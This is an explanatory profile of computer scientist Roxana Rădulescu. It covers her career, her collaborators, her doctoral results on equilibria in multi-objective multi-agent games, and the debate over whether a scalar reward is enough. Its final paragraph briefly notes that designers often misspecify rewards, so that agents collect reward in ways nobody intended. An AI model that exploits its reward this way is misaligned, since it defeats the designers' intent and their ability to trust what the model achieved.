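# Roxana Rădulescu: Career and Research from the VUB AI Lab to Utrecht University

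## Her career, her collaborators and the field she works in

Roxana Rădulescu is a computer scientist and assistant professor at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. She works on multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies how artificial agents can learn to make good decisions when each has several conflicting goals and other agents are deciding at the same time. She completed her doctorate in 2021 at the Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). She has written most of her work on the subject with others, many of them from that lab or close to it.

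### Learning with more than one goal

*Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems*, the summary of a VUB project on researchportal.be, describes a logistics provider that wants to deliver its goods as fast as possible, at the lowest cost and with the least carbon. Suppose the provider uses a computer program to handle its dispatching. In reinforcement learning, the program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the situation (the parcels waiting, the traffic, where the vehicles are), picks an action and receives a reward, which is feedback on the result. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less than immediate ones. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions.

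In the standard set-up the reward is scalar, meaning a single number, so the firm has to decide in advance how many minutes of delay are worth a euro or a kilogram of carbon dioxide, combine everything into one formula and train the agent on that. According to the tutorial slides *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Learning* by Dixit, Rădulescu and Mannion (2024), engineers then tend to look at the resulting behaviour, try to work out what went wrong, adjust the formula and train again, which can take hours or days. Every change to the formula means discarding the existing agent. The three researchers also ask whether engineers should be the people settling such trade-offs at all.

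A vector reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, so each policy has a separate result on each one. Here are four invented policies for the delivery firm, scored from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

| Policy | Speed | Low cost | Low emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel vans | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Cargo bikes | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Electric vans | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Old lorries | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Nobody has a reason to pick the lorries, which are slower and more expensive than the diesel vans and no cleaner. The results of the other three policies make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no objective can be improved without making another worse.

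To choose from the front, the firm needs a utility function, a rule that turns the list of results into one number for how much the firm values them. The usual assumption is only that this number rises when one objective improves and the others stay the same. The simplest such rule multiplies each objective's score by a weight, with the weights summing to one, and adds up the results. If the firm puts 0.6 on speed and 0.2 on each of the other two, the diesel vans get 6.8, the electric vans 5 and the bikes 4.2. If it puts the 0.6 on emissions instead, the bikes score highest, with 7.4.

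No choice of weights makes the electric vans win. They score exactly 5 whatever the weights, while the diesel vans and the bikes between them average 5.5 on every objective, so at least one of those two always scores 5.5 or more. Yet a firm that wanted a balanced service might well prefer the electric vans. If it multiplies the three scores together, which rewards balance, the electric vans come first with 125, against 100 for the bikes and 54 for the diesel vans. Dixit and colleagues give the general result that a weighted sum cannot find policies that lie in a dent in the Pareto front, and they credit it to a 2011 paper by Peter Vamplew and others. If the firm has not settled on a utility function when training starts, the agent can learn a set of policies and the firm can choose among them later.

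Adding a second carrier on the same roads, one that weighs cost and emissions in its own way, makes the problem harder, because the best policy for each now depends on what the other does. Rădulescu's own research starts from situations like this. The abstract of her 2026 keynote *From Friction to Synergy* lists climate change mitigation, tax policy design and traffic management as problems that involve many parties and many goals.

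### From Bucharest to a Brussels doctorate

Rădulescu graduated in computer science from the University Politehnica of Bucharest in 2013, according to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's biography of her. In an early curriculum vitae, she says her bachelor's thesis compared machine-learning methods, including a new classifier, for sorting Romanian blogs by topic. The work became a paper at a 2014 symposium on neural networks. She had spent part of 2012 at the software company AQUASoft, first as an intern and then as a junior programmer.

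She then went to Brussels for a master's in computer science, specialising in artificial intelligence, and finished it in 2015 with the highest distinction. Her thesis was about Dutch pronouns, which can agree with a noun's grammatical gender, which speakers have to know word by word, or follow the noun's meaning. The two systems compete in Flanders. Supervised by Katrien Beuls and Remi van Trijp, she built a language game, a simulation in which artificial speakers interact repeatedly, to explore how a population might shift from the grammatical system to the one based on meaning. She now works on trade-offs, but the thesis was already a study of many agents adapting to one another. She and Beuls followed it with an article in the *Belgian Journal of Linguistics* in December 2016. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel's research portal also lists a 2023 conference talk, with Beuls and two others,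 that combined language games with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

In October 2015 she joined the AI Lab as a doctoral researcher under Ann Nowé. As part of the SMILE-IT project ("Stable MultI-agent LEarnIng for neTworks"), she worked on coordination and congestion, the kind of problem that occurs when too many drivers choose the same road. Judging by their titles, her first papers from the lab had little to do with conflicting objectives. One from 2016 was about human guidance for agents playing the strategy game StarCraft. Two others from that year were about renewable energy. One was a short paper on NRGcoin, a proposed digital currency for green electricity, and the other was on a demonstration platform for exchanging renewable energy over a smart grid.

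The platform won a prize from IBM in June 2016. Rădulescu's curriculum vitae lists it as the "IBM Demonstration Award (III)", where the numeral presumably means third place, and the university's portal lists it as the "IBM Award of Scientific Excellence". These are almost certainly the same prize. The portal names six recipients (Mihaylov, Razo Zapata, Rădulescu, Jurado, Avellana and Nowé), the same six people who wrote the platform paper.

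In *A Utility-Based Perspective on Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu (2020) described her doctoral project as an analysis of how non-linear utility functions change the stable outcomes of games with several objectives, and of whether agents learn better when they model their opponents. Her long-term aim was to get closer to mixed groups of people and machines that could cope with their members' different preferences. VUB awarded her the doctorate in September 2021. Her thesis is titled *Decision Making in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (researchportal.be, *Roxana Radulescu*).

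She stayed in the lab as a postdoctoral researcher. The Vrije Universiteit Brussel lists her among the staff of an applied project on responsible AI that ran until June 2022. On 1 October 2022 she began a junior postdoctoral fellowship from the FWO, the Research Foundation Flanders. The fellowship's project description, *Decision-making in team-reward multi-objective multi-agent domains*, sets out two problems. In one, all the agents receive the same vector reward and serve one user, whose utility function is unknown during learning. The method should then give that user a set of trade-off policies to choose from. In the other, the agents represent different users who weigh the objectives differently, and the method should find policies that strike a compromise between them. The description mentions epidemic control and electricity grids as areas where such problems arise.

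### The move to Utrecht

Rădulescu moved from VUB to Utrecht University well before the fellowship project's listed end date of 31 October 2025, probably between February and October 2024. The *Tutorials* programme for AAMAS 2023, a conference in London, lists her at VUB on 29 May 2023, and a paper from February 2024 still gives her Brussels address. By October 2024, when she taught a tutorial in Santiago de Compostela with Gaurav Dixit and Patrick Mannion, she was introducing herself as an assistant professor at Utrecht.

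Another record suggests that she joined Utrecht University in the spring of 2024. The university lists her talk *Handling Multiple Objectives in Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, given at the University of Exeter on 24 May 2024, under its Intelligent Systems group. Someone could have entered the record later, though, so it doesn't prove that she was at Utrecht in May. No available source gives the month she joined.

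Utrecht University's *People* page lists Rădulescu as an assistant professor in Intelligent Systems, a group within the Department of Information and Computing Sciences, and she gave the same post in early 2026. She is also a member of the Utrecht unit of ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. Older biographies describe her as a postdoctoral researcher, including the one still on her Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) page and a speaker entry from autumn 2024 for her talk *How Risk Attitudes and Uncertainty Impact Cooperation in Public Good Games*. A VUB invitation to a doctoral defence in February 2026 lists her as affiliated with both universities.

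### The people she publishes with

Ann Nowé, a professor at VUB, is Rădulescu's longest-standing collaborator. Their first joint papers, from 2016, were on energy and StarCraft, and Nowé was later the administrative supervisor of Rădulescu's FWO project. Nowé contributed her lab's background in multi-agent learning and some earlier work on conflicting objectives. A 2014 method by Van Moffaert and Nowé for learning a set of policies at once predates Rădulescu's doctorate.

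Rădulescu began writing with Diederik Roijers and Patrick Mannion during her doctorate. The three of them and another colleague wrote a conference paper, *Equilibria in Multi-Objective Games*, and a long survey of the field, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2020). Both start from the idea that a compromise between objectives should be judged by its utility to the people the system serves.

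That idea draws heavily on Roijers's earlier work, which is a standard reference for it. According to the Vrije Universiteit Brussel's *Diederik Roijers* page, he took his doctorate at the University of Amsterdam, worked on social robots at Oxford, held an FWO fellowship at VUB on multi-objective reinforcement learning with guarantees, and was an assistant professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, which is separate from VUB. researchportal.be lists him as a member of the Brussels department from October 2016, a year after Rădulescu began her doctorate. More recently he has combined a post at VUB with one at the City of Amsterdam.

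Mannion works at the University of Galway in Ireland (formerly the National University of Ireland Galway) and came to the subject with applications in mind. Mannion's earlier work includes energy management, but Mannion's favourite example of a problem with both many objectives and many agents is traffic. Mannion has also organised tutorials and workshops with Rădulescu.

Conor Hayes was a doctoral student in Galway, under Mannion, Enda Howley and Roijers. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (2022), Hayes thanks Rădulescu as a collaborator. He specialises in cases where a user has only one chance at a good outcome. A patient choosing a treatment, for example, cares more about their own result than about the average over many patients. Hayes argued that most methods in the field had neglected such cases. He and Rădulescu are the first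 two names on *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, which a large group released as a preprint in March 2021. Both also co-wrote, with others, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a paper on whether a single reward number can ever suffice.

Peter Vamplew was the lead author of *Scalar reward is not enough* and had already co-written the practical guide with Rădulescu and others. Felten's Luxembourg doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lists Vamplew among its examiners as a professor at Federation University Australia. Vamplew was publishing on the limits of weighted sums well before Rădulescu entered the field, and the 2022 argument builds directly on the 2011 result about dents in the Pareto front.

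### Supervision and service to the field

Willem Röpke joined the Brussels lab in 2021 on an FWO fellowship, supervised by Nowé and co-supervised by Rădulescu and Roijers. The university set his thesis defence for 18 February 2026. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) covers both halves of Rădulescu's subject. It begins with single agents and shows how to break the search for a Pareto front into ordinary single-objective problems. It then studies other kinds of solution that match a decision-maker's preferences more closely, and ends with a way to convert games with several objectives into games with one. Röpke and Rădulescu have published together since at least 2022, mostly with Nowé and Roijers.

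Much of Rădulescu's work for the wider field has gone into AAMAS, the annual conference on autonomous agents and multiagent systems. In a statement from early 2026, she says her involvement began with the 2016 meeting in Singapore. She helped organise the conference's workshop on adaptive and learning agents from 2019 to 2021, taught tutorials there in 2023 (with Roijers) and 2024, and co-chaired the doctoral consortium, a programme for PhD students, in 2025. She was also workflow chair of ECAI 2023 and chaired the challenges and competitions of IJCAI 2024, two other large AI conferences. She leads the development of MOMAland, a public collection of test problems for her field.

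The Multi-Objective Decision Making workshop (MODeM) is a smaller, more specialised meeting. It began online in 2021 and has met in person alongside ECAI every year since 2023. Rădulescu sent out the calls for papers for the last two editions, in Bologna in October 2025 (Rădulescu, 2025) and in Bremen in August 2026 (Rădulescu, 2026).

She wrote the 2026 statement as a candidate for the board of IFAAMAS, which Penn State's *IST researcher elected president of global intelligent systems foundation* describes as the nonprofit foundation that organises the AAMAS conference. It is one of the few places where she argues a case in her name alone. She was disappointed that the boom in deep learning had hurt the conference's position in the CORE ranking of computer science venues. To protect the quality of reviews, she proposed that programme committee members oversee doctoral students who review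 papers. She wanted a "Reverse Industry Track", where companies would present their own multi-agent problems to researchers, and a theory track that would connect today's large AI models with older work on agents, including game theory and norms. She also proposed reduced fees and help with travel for researchers from lower-income countries.

IFAAMAS put nine seats, a third of its board, to a vote in March 2026 and has since announced that the election is over. Whether Rădulescu won a seat is unconfirmed. Utrecht University's research portal lists a board membership among her activities but doesn't name the organisation.

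## How agents with several goals should judge a compromise: the doctoral work

Rădulescu's doctoral research is about what should count as a solution when several agents, each with several goals, affect one another's results. Rădulescu's 2020 summary covers the work on stable outcomes and opponent models and includes a classification of such problems. All of this depends on how one compares compromises, which researchers had been doing in different ways since the 1950s.

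### Two ways to define a solution

The simplest setting is a multi-objective normal-form game. Each player picks an action once, at the same time as the others, and receives a payoff vector with one number for each objective. In an ordinary game, where payoffs are single numbers, the standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. With vectors, it is unclear what counts as a gain, for example when a commuter switches to a route that is faster but more expensive.

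In 1959 Lloyd Shapley and Fred Rigby proposed an answer that doesn't require knowing what the players prefer. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if neither player, by changing only their own strategy, can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. There is a good case for leaving preferences out, because people often can't state them, may have reasons to hide them, and may change them when prices change. A solution that doesn't use preferences still applies in these cases, and nobody should object to discarding an outcome that is worse on every objective.

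In their 2019 survey, *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, Rădulescu, Mannion, Roijers and Nowé take the other side and judge a compromise by its utility to users. They argue that without a utility function, a designer can't tell an agent what to optimise or say which of two undominated outcomes is better. Real preferences may also include thresholds, such as a minimum level of service below which nothing else matters, and a list of undominated outcomes doesn't account for these.

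Their approach doesn't require the utility function in advance. A patient choosing between treatments with different chances of a cure and different side effects probably can't write down a formula for the trade-off. The four researchers recommend starting with how the patient will choose and working back to what the algorithm should produce. It should produce a coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best one for every utility function the patient might have. The patient then picks from this set. If it is known only that more of each objective is better, the algorithm has to search the whole Pareto front. If the utility is a weighted sum, a much smaller set is often enough.

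For a single agent, the two positions can lead to much the same list of options, but they diverge when several agents have different preferences.

### Whose reward and whose utility

The survey sorts problems by whether all agents receive the same reward vector and by whose utility counts. The team may share one utility function, each agent may have its own, or a designer may use a social-choice rule to weigh the individual utilities with a goal such as fairness in mind.

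| | Team utility | Social choice | Individual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward** | Coverage set | Mechanism design | Coverage set plus negotiation, or equilibria and stable coalitions |
| **Individual rewards** | Treated as individual utility | Mechanism design | Equilibria and stable coalitions, or coverage sets of best responses |

A delivery firm that owns all its vans belongs in the top left. The vans share one reward and one owner, so the firm needs a coverage set, as it would with a single van. Computing that set is much harder, though, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of vans.

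Players on a quest in an online game also share a reward, since each gets the same experience points, loot and currency, but they value these differently. They could compute a coverage set and bargain over it if the deal is binding. Otherwise they need an outcome that no player wants to leave, such as a Nash equilibrium or a stable coalition, and one may not exist. Igarashi and Roijers had shown in 2017 that stable coalitions can fail to exist even with two objectives and almost identical weighted-sum utilities.

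When the rewards also differ, the agents can't agree on which policies to discard, because a policy that is useless to one may be the best available to another. An agent can still compute a coverage set of its own best replies to a given pattern of behaviour by the others, but it needs a new set for each pattern.

In the social-choice column, the designer might be a government that awards road maintenance contracts and cares about both cost and traffic delays. Mechanism design means setting payments so that bidders do best by reporting their preferences truthfully. But this requires bidders to state their preferences exactly, which the patient couldn't do.

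The researchers leave out the combination of individual rewards and team utility. They treat it as a case of individual utility, because agents that share a utility function but receive different rewards still end up with different utilities. Most of the existing work the researchers found was in the top left cell.

### Averaging before or after

Outcomes usually vary, because of chance or because players randomise. Someone who applies a utility function therefore has to decide whether to do it before or after taking the average. Write p for the payoff vector, u for the utility function and E for the average:

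- Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(p)]
- Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[p])

Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, give the example of a commuter who values a trip by multiplying its speed score by its comfort score. One day's trip scores (0, 2) and the next day's scores (2, 0). Under ESR, each trip is worth 0, so the average is 0. Under SER, the average trip is (1, 1), which is worth 1.

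ESR fits when each outcome matters, as for a commuter who can't be late on any day. SER fits when the average outcome matters, and Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of a commuter who has a monthly travel budget and needs to be on time at least 75% of the time. They noticed that game theorists had mostly assumed ESR, while reinforcement-learning researchers had mostly assumed SER, usually without saying so.

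The choice between ESR and SER makes no difference if the utility function is linear, that is, a weighted sum, because the average of weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the averages. Most earlier theory on games with several objectives used weighted sums, which is probably why the question attracted little attention.

Under ESR, a game with known utility functions can be turned into an ordinary game by replacing each payoff vector with the number each player assigns to it. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game of that kind has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among their actions at random with fixed probabilities. Under SER this replacement fails, because a player's utility depends on the average payoff vector and can't be calculated separately for each outcome.

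### The (Im)balancing Act

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, built a small game to show how much this matters. Two players, known as the row player and the column player, each choose left (L), middle (M) or right (R), and both receive the same vector. The row player's utility is p1² + p2², which is highest when one objective gets everything. The column player's is p1·p2, which is highest when the objectives are equal. The nine combinations of actions lead to five different vectors:

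| Actions (row player's first) | Payoff vector | Utility to row player | Utility to column player |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and L | (4, 0) | 16 | 0 |
| L and M, or M and L | (3, 1) | 10 | 3 |
| L and R, M and M, or R and L | (2, 2) | 8 | 4 |
| M and R, or R and M | (1, 3) | 10 | 3 |
| R and R | (0, 4) | 16 | 0 |

Under ESR, the players play for the utilities in the last two columns. In one equilibrium, the column player always plays M and the row player plays L and R half the time each. The row player gets 10, and switching to M would give 8. The column player gets 3, and switching to L or R would give an average of 2.

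The game has no equilibrium under SER. The two numbers in every payoff vector add up to 4, so any average vector has the form (2 + x, 2 − x). This gives the row player a utility of 8 + 2x² and the column player a utility of 4 − x². The row player therefore wants x as far from zero as possible, while the column player wants it to be zero.

Suppose L scores +1, M scores 0 and R scores −1, and let x be the sum of the two players' average scores. If x isn't zero, the column player can choose a mix that exactly cancels the row player's score. If x is zero, the row player can switch to always playing L or always playing R. At least one of these makes the absolute value of x 1 or more, which raises the row player's utility from 8 to at least 10. One player can therefore always gain by changing strategy. The ESR equilibrium fails for the same reason, because its average vector is (2, 2), worth 8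 to the row player, who could get 10 by always playing L.

Every vector in this game adds up to 4, so one that is better on one objective is always worse on the other. Shapley and Rigby's test therefore accepts every possible pair of strategies as an equilibrium, while the utility-based test under SER accepts none. Neither result helps much in predicting what the players will do, but the utility-based test at least shows who will want to change strategy and in which direction.

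### Adding a shared signal

Players who can't settle on their own may manage it with outside help. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player its part, roughly as a traffic light signals drivers to stop or go. The arrangement is an equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying while the others obey.

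Rădulescu and her co-authors define two versions of the idea for SER. In the single-signal version, the recommendation stays the same over many plays, and each player judges its average payoff given that recommendation. They compare this to an electricity price that holds for an hour or more while households decide every ten minutes whether to run an appliance. In the multi-signal version, a new recommendation arrives at every play, and each player judges its average payoff across all the recommendations.

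For the (Im)balancing Act, their device recommends L to the row player with probability 0.75 and R with probability 0.25, and always recommends M to the column player. A row player told to play L expects (3, 1), worth 10. Playing R instead would give (1, 3), also worth 10, and M would give 8. The same holds if the recommendation is R. The column player expects (2.5, 1.5), worth 3.75. Playing R would also give 3.75, and L would give 1.75. So neither player gains by switching to another action.

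This example has a gap because the definition only considers switches to a single action. If the column player mixed M and R evenly, the average would be (2, 2), worth 4, which is more than 3.75. The gap is easy to fix by recommending L and R to the row player equally often. The column player then gets 4 by obeying, the most it can get, and the row player still can't improve on 10. The gap therefore doesn't affect the theorem that a correlated equilibrium can exist where no Nash equilibrium does.

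It fails when the signal varies. The row player now also averages over its own recommendations, so obeying the original signal gives it (2.5, 1.5), a utility of 8.5, while ignoring the signal and always playing L gives 10. Any signal that took this into account would have the row player always play the same side, and the column player would then move to balance it.

### What the learning agents did

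Rădulescu and colleagues ran each version of the game 100 times, with 10,000 episodes (single plays) per run. The agents kept a running estimate of the payoff vector for each action and used it to calculate their best mix of actions. Without a signal, they never settled, and the outcomes they reached most often all had a payoff of (2, 2), which suits the column player. With a signal, they had to follow it for the first 500 episodes and could then choose freely. They returned to the recommended actions in the single-signal version but drifted away from them in the multi-signal version.

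It is a little surprising that the column agent stuck to M in the single-signal runs, since these agents could have reached 4 by mixing. Each agent made only about a hundred random moves after episode 500, which may have been too few to learn what R was worth.

The researchers also tested a game with the same utility functions but different payoffs, which has three Nash equilibria under SER. Without a signal, the agents reached one of them about 95% of the time. A signal that alternated between the two better equilibria raised the row agent's utility from 13.98 to 14.99 and the column agent's from 4.38 to 5.

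This last game was also a test of opponent modelling, where an agent counts the other's recent actions and uses the pattern to plan its own. In *Opponent Modelling for Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Zhang, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020) ran 100 trials of 3,000 episodes. When neither agent modelled the other, they reached the row agent's favourite equilibrium 26% of the time and the column agent's 65% of the time. The row agent's favourite was reached 71% of the time when only the row agent modelled its opponent, and the column agent's favourite rose to 74% when only the column agent did.

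In games without an equilibrium, modelling the opponent brought no clear advantage, and with badly tuned learning settings it could hurt both agents. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agent was acting on incorrect or outdated information. That makes sense if the opponent keeps changing its strategy, because counting its past moves is then a poor way to predict its next one.

In a follow-up later that year, *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) built agents that also predict how the opponent is about to change its strategy. Because the opponent's utility function is hidden, the agent estimates the next change from past ones using a Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting an unknown function to limited data. The researchers tested several such agents in five games, with 30 trials of 3,000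 episodes each.

In the (Im)balancing Act, one type of agent found a compromise without any signal when playing against another agent of the same type. The row agent split its play about evenly between L and R while the column agent stayed on M, the same pattern as with the repaired signal above. This isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the row agent could gain by always playing L as long as the column agent didn't react. The row agent may keep to the compromise because it expects that reaction. A second type of agent, which made similar predictions but learned by a different method, reached outcomes that favoured the column player. Looking ahead can therefore help where there is no equilibrium, but whether it does depends on the learning method.

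### When an equilibrium is guaranteed

The (Im)balancing Act proves that equilibria can be missing under SER, but it doesn't give a condition under which one must exist. Röpke and colleagues, including Rădulescu, found that a Nash equilibrium exists under SER, for any number of players, if every player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave. Quasiconcave means that a blend of two payoff vectors is never worth less than the worse of the two, so, roughly speaking, such players like balance. The column player in the (Im)balancing Act meets the condition, but the row player doesn't, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are each worth 16 to the row player, while their average, (2, 2), is worth only 8.

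The proof treats each mixed strategy as a single action in a new game with infinitely many actions. An existing theorem guarantees an equilibrium in such games when the payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave.

When players prefer extremes, an equilibrium may not exist, even if all of them share that preference. Röpke and his co-authors give a game where both players have the utility p1² + p2², but one wants their actions to match and the other wants them to differ. In an ordinary game of this type, the players would randomise. These players dislike randomising because it blends different payoff vectors, so the game has no equilibrium. However, an equilibrium can exist without quasiconcavity, as the game with three equilibria shows. Its row player has the same utility as the row player in the (Im)balancing Act.

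Even when both criteria have equilibria, they may have none in common, so a designer who picks the wrong criterion may predict none of the right equilibria. The criteria are more closely related when no player randomises. If payoffs are fixed for each combination of actions, any such equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR. The reverse holds when all utility functions are quasiconvex, meaning that a blend is never worth more than the better of its two parts. A designer can then find all the equilibria without randomising by converting the game to an ordinary one, and these equilibria hold even if some players use ESR and others SER.

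In one of the paper's examples of a mixed group, two residents share a small gym. A casual visitor judges each workout separately (ESR), while an athlete cares about the balance between running and lifting over time (SER). In equilibrium, the visitor always runs and the athlete splits sessions evenly between running and lifting, which gives the athlete a utility of 6.25. If ESR were wrongly applied to the athlete too, always running and always lifting would both be equilibrium strategies for the athlete, each with a utility of only 4.

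Röpke's theorems cover any number of players, but all the learning experiments had two players with two or three actions each, and the situation stayed the same from one play to the next. Traffic, which Rădulescu named as a next step, has many agents and changes constantly. The researchers also wrote the utility functions themselves, and each agent knew its own exactly, even when its opponent's was hidden. The experiments did not test how to get a utility function from a real person, who might be unsure of it or have a reason to lie.

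## Whether a single reward number is enough: the joint paper and the case against it

Rădulescu's doctoral work assumes that agents receive vector rewards. In 2021, four reinforcement-learning researchers at DeepMind argued that a single reward number could be enough for intelligence in general. Rădulescu was one of twelve researchers who disagreed in a joint reply. The dispute mixes three questions that are easier to judge separately: whether one number can express a goal, whether people can work out what that number should be, and whether it is safe to build a powerful agent that maximises it.

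### The case for one number

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) describe a squirrel whose only goal is to minimise hunger. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them in wind and snow, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. The four researchers suggest that all intelligence arises in this way, because an agent in a rich environment needs many such abilities to be good at collecting reward.

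Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will appear without anyone rewarding them specifically, and that the choice of reward may matter little. This is a much stronger claim than that an agent can learn a particular behaviour, such as producing correct sentences, if it is rewarded for exactly that. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent tools or start a company.

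Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these skills together from a reward given only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how fast an agent would learn there.

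"Reward is enough" treats other agents as part of the environment. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium, but a reward maximiser can sometimes do better by exploiting other players' mistakes. The paper says little about conflicting goals. It says that a scalar reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", and it classes multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions don't usually generalise.

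### Where the joint reply agrees and disagrees

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that maximising one number could produce knowledge, imitation and the basic use of language, but they reject the assumption that the reward must be scalar.

Part of their case is biological. Evolution selects for reproduction, but the animals it produces have separate drives such as hunger, thirst and the need for company. The drive for salt alone involves taste receptors, internal signals linked to eating and sensors for the concentration of the blood. Dopamine doesn't look like a single overall reward, because the brain releases it when a reward is unexpected. Some brain regions do seem to represent the value of different goods on a common scale, but the relative values change, and food counts for more when the animal is hungry.

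This is good evidence that animals use several signals, but weaker evidence against a scalar reward. A scalar can depend on the animal's state and give a larger reward for food when the animal is hungry. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that pain and hunger can't share a signal, because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days. But reinforcement-learning agents routinely add up rewards that arrive at different times. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent trained on one number might develop several internal rewards, as animals did under evolution, but they think it is more practical to build them in.

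Their multi-agent argument relies on Rădulescu's doctoral work, which showed that Nash equilibria may not exist when agents have several objectives, and on Igarashi and Roijers' finding that stable coalitions may not exist either. The paper concludes that problems with several agents and several objectives are fundamentally different from those with one objective.

That weakens the DeepMind hypothesis less than it might seem to, since Silver and colleagues don't rely on equilibria. The lack of equilibria also arises only under SER, where players evaluate average payoffs, and not under ESR, where they evaluate each outcome separately. In the coalition case, the players' utilities are known weighted sums, so each player already has one number for every outcome. The instability comes from players weighing the objectives differently.

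### Three outcomes

The technical argument is stronger. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can never select certain compromises, as in the earlier electric van example. Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and its user, who values balance, calculates utility by multiplying the two scores. The table compares a weighted sum, with weight w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, with the user's own utility under each criterion.

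| What the agent does | Weighted sum | Product under ESR | Product under SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (10, 0) | 10w | 0 | 0 |
| Always (0, 10) | 10 − 10w | 0 | 0 |
| Always (4, 4) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| (10, 0) half the time, (0, 10) half the time | 5 | 0 | 25 |

Whatever the weights, either (10, 0) or (0, 10) scores at least 5, so the agent never chooses (4, 4). But a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the designer rewards the agent with the product of the two scores, the agent will choose (4, 4), which is what the user wants under ESR. So the weakness of weighted sums isn't an argument against scalar rewards in general.

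Under SER, the user does best with an even mix of (10, 0) and (0, 10), because the average is (5, 5), which has a utility of 25. No scalar reward for single outcomes can make an agent strictly prefer that mix to both outcomes on their own. If the two outcomes have rewards a and b, the mix has an average reward of (a + b)/2, which is never more than the larger of the two. The designer could make a and b equal, but the agent could then just as well choose (10, 0) every time, which has a utility of 0 for this user.

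Vamplew and colleagues give lexicographic preferences as another goal that a scalar can't represent. These rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, by the first objective, with the second used only to break ties. For example, a user might put safety first and speed second. If both can vary continuously, each level of safety needs its own interval of numbers to rank the speeds within it, and the number line doesn't have room for that many separate intervals. But if the list of outcomes is finite, the designer can number them from worst to best, so the claim needs a qualification, at least when chance plays no part.

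### When a scalar is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what preferences must be like for a scalar reward to express them. They were examining an older idea of Richard Sutton's, one of the four DeepMind authors, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a scalar reward that depends only on the latest step can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

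- **Completeness:** of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
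- **Temporal indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a scalar reward, but that reward may depend on the agent's entire history. The fifth axiom removes that dependence.

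The user who wants the even mix violates independence. Under SER, this user values (10, 0) and (0, 10) equally, so swapping one for the other half the time should leave the utility at 0, but it raises it to 25.

Lexicographic preferences violate continuity. Suppose outcome A is safe and fast, B is safe and slow, and C is unsafe. If the user compares average safety first, A for certain is better than B, but any gamble between A and C with a tiny chance of C is worse than B. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, even though there are only three outcomes. In practice, a single reward number can still work for an agent choosing from a finite set of policies if the weight on safety is large enough.

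Bowling and colleagues note that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones, but only by breaking at least one axiom. The commuter with a monthly travel budget breaks an axiom but doesn't seem confused. A scalar reward can still accommodate that commuter if the whole month is treated as one outcome. Alternating between (10, 0) and (0, 10) then gives a monthly average of (5, 5), and the agent can receive a scalar reward for that average at the end of the month, though it has to keep track of the month so far.

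This doesn't work for everyone. A parent with one ticket and two children might prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. The parent makes this choice only once, so the outcome can't be averaged over a longer period.

### Working out the number

Even if a suitable scalar reward exists, a designer still has to find it. Vamplew and colleagues point out that describing a squirrel as maximising "survival" doesn't tell an engineer how to design a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour. Designers often get rewards wrong even in simple systems, and agents then collect reward in ways nobody intended.

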